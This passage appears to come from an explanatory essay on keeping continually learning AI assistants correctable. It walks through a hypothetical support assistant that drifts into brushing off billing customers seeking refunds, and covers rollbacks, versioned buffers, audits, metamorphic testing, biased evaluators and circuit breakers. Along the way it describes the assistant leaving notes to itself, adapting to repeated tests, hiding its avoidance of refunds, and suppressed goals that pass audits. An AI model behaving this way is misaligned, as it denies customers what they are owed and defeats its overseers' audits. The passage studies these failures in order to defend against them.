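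Restoring earlier weights also leaves everything outside the weights unchanged. If the assistant had written notes telling itself to send billing customers a long form, the July model would still read them. The customers who gave up in August would still be without their refunds unless someone reopened their tickets. And if the goal developed so slowly that no test could show when it began, the developer might restore a checkpoint that already had it.

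Versioned buffers record when each example entered and which model wrote it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends similar records for deployed agents, with the versions of the model, prompts, tools and policies attached to every logged action. A versioned buffer would let the developer delete everything the assistant wrote after 1 August without having to identify the brush-offs. This is safer than filtering by content, because model-written text can carry traits that no reader would notice. But the deletion would miss bad examples that people wrote before August, and it wouldn't undo what the assistant has already learned from the deleted entries.

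An audit before each refresh would probably have prevented the September mistake. At a 20% brush-off rate, a test on 20 billing disputes would have had a 99% chance of producing at least one brush-off. But the audit would have had to include billing disputes, and in August nobody had a reason to single them out.

In the keynote, Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which needs less foresight. It checks that the answer stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter, so it works even when the correct answer changes over time. For example, the assistant should be as helpful to a customer writing in Portuguese as to one writing in English, whatever the current refund rules are. This test would not detect the problem if the assistant habitually brushed off both customers.

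Other failures affect audits of any kind. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that some harmful patterns appear only over long histories of interaction, so testers should vary, for example, repetition, pauses between sessions and the order in which a user reveals information. An audit of single replies would miss an assistant that is polite in every reply but never resolves the dispute. Chan adds that a model may adapt to tests its developer repeats often, particularly if the results feed back into training.

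The auditor may also overrate updates. In simulations, *Evidence-Governed Adoption* compared a simple rule for accepting updates with a stricter one. When the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25 on the simulation's scale, the simple rule accepted harmful updates in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while the stricter rule never did. When the bias was 0.10, neither rule accepted any harmful updates. An evaluator can therefore seem reliable until its error passes some threshold. If the support assistant's auditor counts closed tickets as successes, it will rate brush-offs as an improvement.

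Automatic triggers could catch problems between audits. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes releasing an update to a few users first and reverting it if warning signs appear. For a support product, the obvious warning sign is a rise in customers writing back, but brush-offs reduce the number who do. *Angles of attack* reports a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues for circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when monitors can no longer predict how a model will behave. A steady increase in brush-offs might be too predictable to trigger them.

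The remaining precaution is to correct a model before consolidating it. If the developer had found the habit on 31 August and trained against it before the refresh, the May anchor would still have helped the correction. Before saving the corrected model as an anchor, the developer should also check whether brief retraining brings the goal back, because SAU's results show that a merely suppressed goal can pass an ordinary audit. This check works only for goals the developer knows how to provoke. If the assistant had also learned to avoid mentioning refunds, and nobody looked for that, the new anchor would include the avoidance even if the developer had successfully corrected the brush-offs before the refresh.
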